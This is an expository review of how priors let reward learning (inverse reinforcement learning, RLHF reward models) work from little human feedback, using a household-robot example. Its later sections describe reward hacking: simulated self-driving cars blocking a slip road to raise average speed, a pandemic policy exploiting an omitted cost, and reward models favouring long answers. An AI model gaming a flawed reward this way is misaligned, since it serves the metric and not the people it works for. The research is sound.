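# What prior assumptions about human values let reward learning work from little feedback

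## Reward learning and why a few answers leave many values possible

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do or from the answers they give. It produces a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions according to what someone wants, so that a computer can maximise the score. Engineers use reward learning where they cannot write the rule by hand. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even fitting a peg into a hole takes a non-trivial reward function when camera images are the only input. Most tasks that involve people take far more complicated ones.

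Feedback is evidence about what a person wants, in the form of demonstrations, comparisons, ratings or written answers. People have limited patience for giving it, and a small amount fits many reward functions. A learner favours some of these functions over others because of its prior, which is the set of assumptions it started with. When feedback is scarce, the prior largely determines which reward function is learned.

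### Rewards in a sequential task

Reward learning mostly concerns tasks in which one action changes what the next can achieve. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard description, known as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy maximises the expected value of

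r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The reward function does not include the heater, so the thermostat has to learn by trial and error to run it when the room is cold.

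Suppose a household robot has to tidy rooms. A state records where the robot and all the objects are, and the actions are the robot's movements. One candidate reward function, "be quick", subtracts one point for every second until the room is tidy. Another, "be quick but break nothing", also subtracts 100 points for each breakage. The owner has the second in mind and shows the robot how to tidy three times, but all three demonstrations happen to take place in rooms without fragile objects.

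### Demonstrations and comparisons

Learning from the owner's tidy-ups is a case of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. The engineers used data from 110 million trips, far more evidence than a robot in one household will ever have.

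The owner could instead watch two clips of the robot at work and pick the better one. These comparisons let the designer ask about situations that no demonstration reached, but Gleave and Toyer observe that answering them takes more mental effort.

Developers also use comparisons to train language models on human preferences. Pretraining teaches a neural network to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Nobody marks that text as good or bad. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers use to build other models, including reward models. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied the name and then, in the sample that Lambert prints, continued with senators, gambling law and calendar trivia. Fine-tuning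 is further training of an existing network on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it, for example, to turn a base model into an assistant. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on people's preferences to give any piece of text a single score. They usually take a language model, often one that has already had some fine-tuning, add a small output layer that produces one number, and fine-tune the whole network on pairs of answers where a person preferred one to the other.

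A language model then learns to produce answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is now one of several training stages, and Lambert describes newer ones that reward answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics. For preferences that no program can check, a learned reward model is still the standard tool.

### From choices to evidence

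To infer a reward function from how the owner tidies up or answers a question, the learner needs a human choice model, which is an assumed link between what a person wants and what they do or answer. The simplest model is that people always act optimally. Under that assumption, a single mistake would rule out the owner's actual reward function, so most work uses a less strict assumption.

The standard model for demonstrations considers whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of states and actions from start to finish:

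P(trajectory) ∝ exp(total reward of the trajectory)

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived a model in which trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each additional point of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by about 2.7. They started from the principle that a model should match the observed behaviour and add as few other assumptions as possible. They tested it on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips the model had not seen, its most likely route shared 79% of its length with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

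Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same exponential to single actions. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(α Q), where Q is the highest total reward the person can expect after taking it, and α is how much the learner trusts the person to choose well. At α = 0 the person acts at random, and as α grows they get closer to always choosing the best action. Physicists call this exponential form the Boltzmann distribution, so a person who chooses this way is called "Boltzmann-rational".

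The two versions can assign different probabilities to the same route. Suppose that three equally good routes lead from A to B and that two of them share their first stretch. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action-by-action model, the driver first chooses between two stretches with equal probability, so the two overlapping routes get a quarter each and the separate route gets a half. The same drive therefore counts as different evidence about what the driver wants, depending on how we assume drivers choose. Ziebart and colleagues regard the unequal probabilities as a defect, because routes with the same reward should not differ in probability merely because of where the forks lie.

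For comparisons the standard is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it is two points higher, 88%. The formula is the exponential rule applied to two options, since it equals exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

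A choice model supplies the probability of the feedback given a reward function. What the learner wants is the reverse, and Bayes' rule provides it. Writing R for a reward function and D for the feedback,

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before any feedback from the person concerned. P(D | R) is the likelihood, which comes from the human choice model. P(R | D) is the posterior, the probability of R after that feedback. P(D) is the same for every R and only makes the probabilities sum to one. The hypothesis space is the set of candidates to which the prior gives nonzero probability. Any candidate outside it stays at zero no matter how much feedback the learner receives.

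Ramachandran and Amir sought a probability distribution over reward functions, because a typical inverse reinforcement learning problem gives too little information to single out one. In their four-state example, an expert's policy keeps circling among the states. At least three reasonable reward functions explain this behavior, each placing the high reward in a different state.

### What the three tidy-ups leave open

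The ambiguity in that small example is general. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and found that the set is large. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that are weighted sums of features, with w for the weights. Whenever the expert takes action a in state s, each alternative action b gives one inequality,

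w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

where μ(s, a) lists how much of each feature the expert can expect in total after action a. Weights of zero satisfy all of these at once: if nothing carries any reward, every way of behaving is optimal.

For the robot, let the features be seconds spent and objects broken. In a room with nothing fragile, no action breaks anything, so the second entry of the difference is always zero and the weight on breakages drops out of every inequality. The tidy-ups therefore fit weights of −100, 0 and +100 equally well, though +100 would mean the owner likes things being broken. An exponential choice model rules out the all-zero reward function, which predicts aimless wandering where the owner moved with purpose, but it still leaves the weight on breakages undetermined.

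Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. However, it changes how consistently the choice model predicts people will pick the better option, so a learner that must also estimate the person's error rate cannot distinguish strong preferences with frequent mistakes from weak preferences with few. Adding a constant is harmless in the Bradley–Terry model, where only differences in reward matter. For sequential tasks, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, limits this claim to tasks whose length is fixed or otherwise controlled. For example, if the robot's "be quick" reward subtracts one point per second, adding two points per second turns that penalty into a one-point bonus, and the best policy is never to finish the task.

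A subtler harmless change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. For example, the robot could gain an extra point for every toy that goes into the box and lose one for every toy that comes out. Without discounting, all complete tidy-ups of a given room then earn the same total bonus, whatever happened on the way, so their ranking does not change.

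*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a theorem that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 for economists' models of choice. The theorem shows that, with enough data and strong assumptions, the reward functions that fit a person's behavior differ only by a potential. It assumes the learner knows how the environment works, how the person discounts the future, what form the person's errors take, and the probability of every action in every state. Three examples of tidying up can't supply all those probabilities, because they cover only a small fraction of the states a household robot will encounter.

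Whether the remaining ambiguity does harm depends on how the learned reward will be used. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f(R) be the feedback that a reward function R would generate in unlimited quantity, and let g(R) be what the designer wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. For a tidying robot that will only ever work in rooms without fragile objects, "be quick" and "be quick but break nothing" pass this test. They fail if the robot will also work in a room with a vase, and more feedback from rooms without fragile objects cannot help.

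Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. In the three demonstration rooms, the two reward functions assign equal totals to every possible trajectory, so the likelihoods are identical and cancel. If the learner's prior makes "be quick" nine times as probable as the alternative, the ratio is still nine to one after three demonstrations, and more demonstrations in these rooms would not change it.

Demonstrations from different situations help narrow down the possible values. Brown and Niekum describe a six-cell grid in which a single demonstration doesn't show whether the expert dislikes the grey cell more than the white ones. If the expert had started from the top right corner, where the best path goes around the grey cell, one demonstration would have revealed as much as the complete policy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues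 (2026) study the set of reward functions consistent with a collection of imperfect demonstrations. Adding demonstrations never enlarges this set, and is guaranteed to shrink it if the new demonstrator spends enough time in situations no earlier demonstrator visited and acts well enough there.

A comparison can do the same for the robot. Suppose the straight path past the vase takes ten seconds and knocks it over, while a detour takes fourteen. The straight path scores four points higher under "be quick", so the Bradley–Terry model gives the owner less than a 2% chance of preferring the detour. Under "be quick but break nothing", that preference is almost certain. If the two functions started out equally likely and the owner prefers the detour, the probability of the careful function rises from 50% to about 98%. If its prior probability had been only one in a thousand, the same answer would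 have raised it to about 5%.

Somebody has to think of asking about the vase first, though, and the answer barely distinguishes a penalty of 10 points for breaking it from a penalty of 100, because the owner would be almost as likely to give that answer under either. It also doesn't show whether the owner minds a scratched floor or a frightened cat. Each of these could have its own question, but a home contains more such matters than anyone will answer questions about, and nobody thinks of most of them until something goes wrong.

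So a learner has to choose among the reward functions that fit the feedback, and any rule for choosing favours some values over others. Ng and Russell proposed, as a natural heuristic, picking a reward function that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir later proved that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, the resulting algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior, in which most states have rewards close to zero. Designers who choose their priors deliberately base them on hand-built structure, a preference for simple reward functions, families of related tasks, other people's preferences, or pretrained language models.

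## How a prior replaces missing feedback

A learner needs fewer answers if its prior already favours the right reward function. Simple arithmetic shows how many fewer, and how much harm the prior does if it favours the wrong function.

### Counting the answers saved

Suppose an owner might or might not care about each of just 20 things. That gives 2²⁰ possible reward functions, a little over a million. If all of them are equally likely, each yes/no answer can at best halve the number of candidates. A learner therefore needs at least 20 answers to identify the right one, even if the owner never makes a mistake.

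The entropy of the prior, −Σ p log₂ p, measures this starting uncertainty in bits. A uniform prior over a million candidates has an entropy of about 20 bits. A prior that gives eight candidates a probability of 1/8 each, and the rest zero, has an entropy of 3 bits, so three yes/no answers are enough to identify the right candidate. For any prior, the average number of error-free yes/no answers needed is at least the entropy. A learner that can ask any yes/no question can keep that average less than one answer above the entropy.

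A prior reduces the feedback needed only when it gives the owner's values high probability. Suppose it divides 99% of its probability equally among eight reward functions and spreads the last 1% evenly over the other million. The entropy is about 3.25 bits, and the best sequence of questions takes 3.3 answers on average. An owner with one of the eight likely reward functions gives three or four answers. Any other owner gives about 24, four more than under the uniform prior.

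People also make mistakes, so a real answer carries less than one bit. If someone picks their preferred option 80% of the time, each answer supplies about 0.28 bits. At that rate, getting 20 bits takes about 72 answers, and getting 3 bits takes about 11.

Unreliable answers are often easier to analyse using odds. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two reward functions after an answer equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the answer's probabilities under the two functions. For our 80% reliable owner, the ratio is 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the owner's true reward function, five answers in its favour multiply its odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, making them just better than even. An answer against it cancels one in its favour, so the odds depend on the net number of answers in its favour. Since one answer in five is a mistake, reaching a net five takes a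 little over eight questions on average. Two more net answers raise the probability of the true function to 94%.

If the prior odds had been a million to one against, ten net answers would have brought them to even. The number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds, so a few answers can correct a badly mistaken prior as long as the questions distinguish the right reward function from the wrong one.

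When the unknown is a single proportion, a prior can be expressed as imaginary answers, or pseudo-counts. Let p be the chance that an owner prefers a careful tidy-up to a quick one. A Beta(a, b) distribution for p has mean a/(a + b). Each real answer of "careful" adds one to a, and each "quick" adds one to b. A Beta(8, 2) prior acts like eight earlier answers of "careful" and two of "quick", with a mean of 0.80. If a new owner chooses "quick" three times, the distribution becomes Beta(8, 5), with a mean of 0.62. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), would have become Beta(1, 4), with a mean of 0.20.

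With the first prior, the robot still expects this owner to prefer careful tidying, even though the owner has asked it to hurry every time. It would take 30 such answers to lower the mean to 0.20. Beta(80, 20) also starts at 0.80, but three contrary answers only lower it to 0.78. Two priors can start with the same mean but need very different amounts of feedback to change it.

### When feedback washes out the prior

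In logarithms, the odds calculation becomes a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + the sum over answers of log(likelihood ratio)

The first term is fixed, while the sum gains a term with every answer. With enough informative answers, the sum dominates and the prior "washes out", as statisticians say, so learners that started with different priors reach the same conclusion.

This never happens for a reward function outside the hypothesis space, and the learner can become confident of something false. Suppose the robot's candidate reward functions involve only time and breakages, but the owner also doesn't want the cat frightened. When the owner prefers the slow route around the sleeping cat, the robot has to treat the answer as a mistake or as a sign that time matters little. More such answers make the second explanation more probable, and the robot starts taking slow routes even in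 rooms without a cat.

More feedback also doesn't reduce the prior's influence on the choice between reward functions that predict all the feedback equally well. For example, the two reward functions above predicted the same tidy-ups in rooms with nothing to break, so only the prior could favor one over the other.

A stronger assumption about the person can sometimes break such a tie. Brown and Niekum describe a row of cells in three colours where one demonstration fits several policies. Ordinary Bayesian IRL assigns the same likelihood to the reward functions behind all these policies. They add the assumption that the demonstrator is a teacher who picks informative examples. A teacher who liked one colour best would have shown a different path, so the likelihood favours one policy over the others. In a ball-sorting task with computer-generated lessons, the learner that made this assumption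 needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. This advantage depends on the person actually teaching. An owner who is just tidying up may show the robot the same thing repeatedly.

### Priors over states and features

Explicit priors over reward functions go back to the Bayesian IRL of Ramachandran and Amir, who recommend choosing the prior to suit the task. If most states carry negligible reward, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian distribution centred on zero. The Laplacian has a sharper peak and thicker tails, so it favours many rewards near zero and a few large ones. For planning problems, where only a few goal states matter, they suggest a U-shaped Beta distribution, which favours rewards near the bottom or top of the range. A designer who is "completely agnostic" can use a uniform distribution.

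Even a uniform prior contains strong assumptions. If 100 states have independent rewards drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the average reward has a 95% probability of lying between −0.11 and 0.11. Independence also means that evidence that breaking a vase in the hall is bad has no bearing on whether breaking one in the kitchen is bad.

Ramachandran and Amir used an Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, under which neighbouring states are likely to have similar rewards. They tested it on generated adventure games in which a player looks for treasure and avoids guards and traps. Neighbouring states in these games differ in one fact, such as whether a door is locked, and that fact often doesn't affect the reward. The learner recovered the true rewards significantly better with this prior than with a uniform or Gaussian one.

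Other algorithms besides Ng and Russell's also have a hidden prior. Choi and Kim (2011) showed in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier IRL algorithms amount to looking for the reward function with the highest posterior probability, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

Most designers reduce the feedback needed by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features they have listed. In one of Brown and Niekum's experiments, a grid has 81 cells and eight yes/no features, so the learner has to find eight weights instead of 81 separate rewards. On average, 17 examples, each showing the right action in one cell, were enough to teach a policy that chose the wrong action in fewer than 1% of cells. But an algorithm with access to the reward function had picked the most useful examples, so a learner given less useful ones would need more.

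Once the designer has fixed the list of features, anything missing from it has a weight of exactly zero, which is why the robot overlooked the cat. Brown and Niekum say that the weighted sum is not a restrictive assumption, because a feature can be any function of the state, but this is true only before the list is fixed.

The weights need a prior too, and a common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero. Under this prior, very large weights are improbable, and people are as likely to want more of a feature as less of it. The second assumption is absurd for breakages. After three tidy-ups with nothing fragile in the room, the weight on breakages still has a mean of zero. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is best for the average reward function under the posterior. A robot using this policy will knock over a vase to save four seconds.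 If the prior had centred the weight on −50, the robot would take the detour after the same three demonstrations.

### Assuming that few things matter

A sparsity prior is the assumption that most features have no effect on what a person wants. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) argues that this is true of people. Someone choosing a smartphone, for example, may care about the price, the camera and the interface, but not about where the factory is. The paper shows that with d features and n comparisons, the best achievable error is proportional to d/n, but falls to k log(d/k)/n if only k of the features matter. If ten out of 10,000 features matter, reaching the same error takes about 145 times fewer comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

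Reaching this rate exactly requires trying every possible set of k features, which would take far too long. Yao and colleagues therefore study a practical method that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This method gives the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior, and it nearly matches the best rate if the features vary independently enough across the comparisons. Without that condition, they guarantee only an error proportional to √(k log d / n), so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Methods that assume sparsity beat the usual ones in their experiments on synthetic data and on comparisons of language model answers.

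Their error measure covers only the comparisons in the data. It averages the squared errors in the predicted difference between the two options in each pair, so a feature that never differs within a pair contributes nothing. If all the comparisons come from rooms without fragile objects, a robot could have zero error and still be wrong about breakages. The features also differ when the learner is a reward model, where they are usually the internal activations of a language model. If a person judges answers by three criteria, those criteria may not correspond to three of the activations.

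Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, built a version for reward models that does not rely on raw activations. Their network represents each answer as a list of learned factors, and the reward is the sum of each factor's strength times its weight. Gamma priors on the strengths and weights make both non-negative and keep most of them close to zero. Using these priors means assuming that a few merits explain why people prefer an answer, and that a fault can lower the score only by weakening a merit.

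On RewardBench, a benchmark in which reward models have to identify the better of two answers, a small model with these priors did as well after 1,000 training comparisons as a standard reward model did after 20,000. With 40,000 comparisons it scored 72.5% against the standard model's 64.5%, and with 400,000 it scored 73.2% against 68.2%. The gap narrowed as expected, since a prior matters less when there is more data, but the standard model did not catch up even with ten times as many comparisons.

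The priors also reduced a well-known bias toward long answers. On a test set whose worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Duan and colleagues did not give the model any information about length. They attribute the drop to sparsity, which pushes the weights of misleading factors toward zero. Sparsity could also push down the weight of a genuine concern that rarely affects people's choices, because that concern also looks like a weak signal in the data.

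People's wants may also change over time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, assume that such changes are rare. Their algorithm looks for the reward function with the fewest changes that explains the behaviour. They tested it on a simulated agent in a 25-cell grid whose reward changed five times in 50 steps. Given the agent's exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes. It found an average of 1.1 changes from 200,000 recorded trajectories and 3.5 from a million, and it needed eight million to find all five every time. With too little data, the algorithm underestimates how often someone's wants have changed, because it chooses the fewest changes consistent with the data.

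Shehab and colleagues also tested a low-rank prior, the assumption that the reward at every moment is a mixture of the same few features, without specifying the features. The simulated agent wanted to reach home and water in varying proportions. The algorithm learned from its behaviour in an open grid and was then tested in two grids with new obstacles. Its policies predicted the agent's behaviour in the new grids almost as well as policies based on the true reward, and better than those of two earlier methods. The true reward was a mixture of two features, so these results show how well the prior can work when it is correct.

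### Correcting a hand-written reward

Designers often have a rough version of the reward before they collect any feedback. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep this rough reward r₀ and learn only a correction r′, so that

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a)

The method follows from Bayes' rule. Take a Gaussian prior over the reward, centred on r₀, with standard deviation σ. Its logarithm is −(r − r₀)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and r − r₀ is simply r′. The MAP estimate maximises the log likelihood plus the log prior, so the best correction is the one that minimises

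−log P(D | r₀ + r′) + ‖r′‖² / (2σ²)

The first term falls as the corrected reward predicts people's choices better, while the second rises as the corrected reward moves further from the hand-written reward, r₀. Where the feedback provides no information, only the second term affects the correction, so the correction is zero and the reward remains r₀.

For the robot, let r₀ be "be quick" and let the correction be a penalty of c points for breaking the vase. The owner prefers a fourteen-second detour to the ten-second path that breaks the vase, and the Bradley–Terry model gives that answer a probability of 1/(1 + exp(4 − c)). If σ is 1, one answer raises c from 0 to about 0.96, and the robot still takes the faster path. The two paths tie when c reaches 4, which takes eight identical answers, so the robot needs a ninth to prefer the detour. If σ is 10, one answer raises c to about 6.6, which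 is enough for the robot to take the detour. The number of answers needed thus depends on the width of the prior, which expresses how far the designer trusts the hand-written reward.

In their experiments, Cao and colleagues replaced the squared penalty with a hard limit. They rescaled r₀ and kept the correction at each step between −1 and 1, which gives larger corrections zero probability. Simulated robot arms had to press buttons and open doors, and a program made the comparisons. These tasks usually use 5,000 comparisons. With only 500 to 2,500, the versions that started from a reward written by hand or by a language model succeeded at least 85% of the time. PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns the entire reward from comparisons, fell below 60% at the low end of that range.

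The rough reward also made the learner more tolerant of wrong answers. With 10% of answers wrong, an earlier method without a rough reward pressed the button successfully 16% of the time, against 99% for the version with a hand-written reward. With 15% wrong, the rates were 2% and 46%. The rough rewards were far from complete, since the arm succeeded at most 60% of the time in tests that used them without correction. Even a hand-written reward with its sign reversed did not prevent success, because the correcting network receives that reward, r₀, as an input and can learn that low values are good.

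Five volunteers also supplied 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the agent trained on the corrected reward again learned faster than PEBBLE. The screen showed the volunteers each clip's total reward as a guide, so this result is weaker evidence about human feedback.

A rough reward that only leaves things out is easier to correct than one that leads the learner into bad behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested rewards that lead to bad behaviour in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. In one simulation, the hand-written reward was the average speed of traffic on a motorway, and the self-driving cars learned to block the slip road so nobody could join. In another, the reward for a pandemic policy omitted the political cost of lockdowns, and the learner kept strict restrictions when infections were low. The plain residual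 method did poorly in these tests even with many comparisons. It chose its clips mainly from policies trained on the faulty reward, and those clips provided little information about better behaviour.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead compare the learner's behaviour with that of a reference policy, which may be mediocre, such as one that imitates a few examples of human driving. They also add a more specific prior about hand-written rewards, which is that designers tend to reward bad behaviour too much and seldom reward good behaviour too little. If the hand-written reward already ranks a pair of clips as the person does, they penalise any correction to either clip's score. If it ranks the pair wrongly, they penalise only corrections to the preferred clip's score, so the learner mostly lowers the score of the rejected one. The penalties shrink each round, so feedback can override the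 prior if it is wrong.

After two rounds of feedback, their method was ahead of every alternative in three of the four simulations, and by the end it matched or beat every alternative in all four. It beat them even in a diabetes simulation where the belief was false, because the rough reward penalised good treatment for being expensive. The residual method, when given the same penalties but left to choose clips in its original way, needed more comparisons than their method in every simulation except traffic. So the prior did not remove the need to ask about the right situations. All the answers came from a program that knew the true reward, and each result averages only three runs.

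### Training settings that act as priors

Some assumptions that replace missing feedback appear in papers only as training settings. Weight decay, for example, shrinks all of a network's weights slightly toward zero at each training step. In ordinary gradient descent, it has the same effect as a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and stronger decay corresponds to a smaller σ.

Early stopping can have a similar effect. Suppose the robot learns the vase penalty c by gradient descent, starting from zero, with no explicit prior and one answer from the owner. With a step size of 0.1, c passes 4 after about 50 steps. The robot will break the vase if the designer stops training after 40 steps and go around it if the designer stops after 60, even though the designer specified nothing about vases in either case.

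Researchers usually pick such settings by trial and error. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained with and without weight decay, for 50, 100 or 200 passes through the data, and kept the settings that best predicted held-out comparisons. For their correction network, they chose weight decay in the traffic simulation but not in the pandemic or diabetes simulations. The comparisons they used for tuning included behaviour from a policy trained on the true reward, which a designer facing a new task would not have. Duan and colleagues have a setting that directly multiplies the influence of their priors, and say the best results may require tuning it.

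The starting point of training also matters. In a small gardening simulation, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to start the learner from random weights, because it did not exploit the flaw in the hand-written reward when it started from the reference policy. Cao and colleagues compared two ways to use a reward learned from demonstrations. Success in the button-pressing task levelled off at 20% when they used the learned reward as the starting point for a network and then trained that network on comparisons, but reached 100% when they kept the learned reward fixed and trained a separate correction.

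The starting point and weight decay matter most for features that never vary in the feedback. In a simple weighted-sum model without weight decay, the robot keeps whatever weight on breakages it had before training. With weight decay, that weight drifts toward zero, so a robot that started with a strong aversion to breaking things gradually loses it while learning to tidy empty rooms.

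## Whether simplicity can tell values apart from mistakes

The priors described so far were over reward functions, and the calculations assumed that the human choice model was correct. The standard models allow for mistakes, but only random ones. Suppose the owner minds breaking things but consistently misjudges the gap beside the vase. They take the straight path, which saves four seconds, and break a vase every time. One candidate reward function is "be quick", and the other also subtracts six points for a breakage. An exponential choice model gives the straight path a probability of 98% under "be quick" and 12% under the careful function. Each accident therefore multiplies the robot's odds in favour of "be quick", the wrong function, by about eight, and three accidents multiply them by about 560.

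To treat the accidents as accidents, the robot needs to know how the owner makes mistakes. The designer can build that knowledge into the choice model, or the robot can try to infer the owner's wants and mistakes together, preferring the simplest explanation of what it sees.

### How accurate a choice model has to be

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens when the choice model is slightly wrong. The learner is given the person's exact policy, so none of its error comes from limited data. The person turns their true reward function into that policy by some process g. The learner assumes a different process f and picks a reward function R′ for which f(R′) equals the policy. The error is the distance between R′ and the true reward function, on a scale that ignores harmless changes such as potential shaping.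 The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart.

Most of the results are negative. If the policy can be off even slightly, no choice model that varies continuously with the reward can guarantee an error below 1. This is because a very weak preference and its opposite both produce nearly random behaviour, so a slight disturbance can turn one into the other. Fixing the overall size of the reward function doesn't help, because harmless shaping can account for nearly all of it.

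The guarantee also fails if the learner assumes a discount factor that differs at all from the person's, and the error can then reach 0.5 or more. Suppose the owner can go from the hall to the bedroom directly or through the kitchen, and a new reward function adds 900 points for entering the kitchen and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9 the two changes cancel, so a learner that assumes 0.9 cannot tell the new reward function from the old one. But if the owner's discount factor is really 0.91, the new function makes the kitchen route 10 points worse. Larger additions and subtractions can make this difference as large as one likes, however close the two discount factors are.

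The same happens if the learner is wrong about how the environment works. On a slippery floor, for example, a step to the right might end straight ahead or on either diagonal, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes then has the same average as a reward of −1 for straight ahead and 2 for each diagonal. Steps to the left have the same rewards with the signs reversed. The two reward functions are indistinguishable on the slippery floor, but on a firm floor, where every step goes straight, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

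Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that under the standard Boltzmann-rational model, a learner can be wrong about how consistently a person chooses and still rank all policies correctly, because that mistake only rescales the reward.

These are worst cases, and a single awkward pair of reward functions can break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate point out that a prior could rule out such pairs. If the true reward function is probably simple and the learner considers only simple ones, the guarantee needs to hold only among those.

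Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful, though they also have a negative result. When actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. They think such a person is unlikely in practice, because the deviations must occur at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

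They then add a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. A better choice model then lowers the limit on the error.

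Hong and colleagues tested this in small grids with a distant goal and a nearer stopping place. Simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, when the learner's model diverged only slightly from how people actually chose, the errors in the inferred reward were small. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad. The players did not allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then gave the learner choice models that mixed this imitation with near-optimal play. The inferred reward became more accurate as the share of imitation in the model increased. This shows how much a better choice model can improve the inferred reward, but it does not show how to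 get such a model for a task where nobody knows the reward.

Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, while Skalse and Abate find that any error can be ruinous. The main difference is in the hypothesis space. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner knows the whole reward function except for one number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the pad. This rules out anything like the 900-point kitchen bonus, so a small error in the discount factor can do little harm. A strong prior over rewards can therefore protect a learner from a faulty choice model if the prior is right.

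Hong and colleagues' guarantee is also loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, their formula limits the divergence to 100, which permits almost any disagreement between the model and the person. Skalse and Abate add that the guarantee measures error by the squared distance between rewards. Two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. The guarantee also assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

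### Misjudging the person's options

A choice model compares what someone did with what they could have done, so it also needs the right list of options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper packet beside it. When there is only one option, every reward function gives it a probability of 1, so the purchase is no evidence of what the shopper likes. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

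Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grids, where reaching the goal earned two points and crossing lava usually lost points. They gave the simulated person a random set of routes to choose from and had the robot assume a different set. They then compared the robot's results with those of a robot that knew the correct set. The typical loss was zero, since most errors did not change the robot's behaviour.

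Some errors cancel out on average. Suppose the person would pick the same route from either set. If the robot loses by assuming the larger set when the smaller one is correct, it gains exactly as much by assuming the smaller set when the larger one is correct. In the simulations, assuming too many options helped slightly in this situation, and assuming too few hurt slightly.

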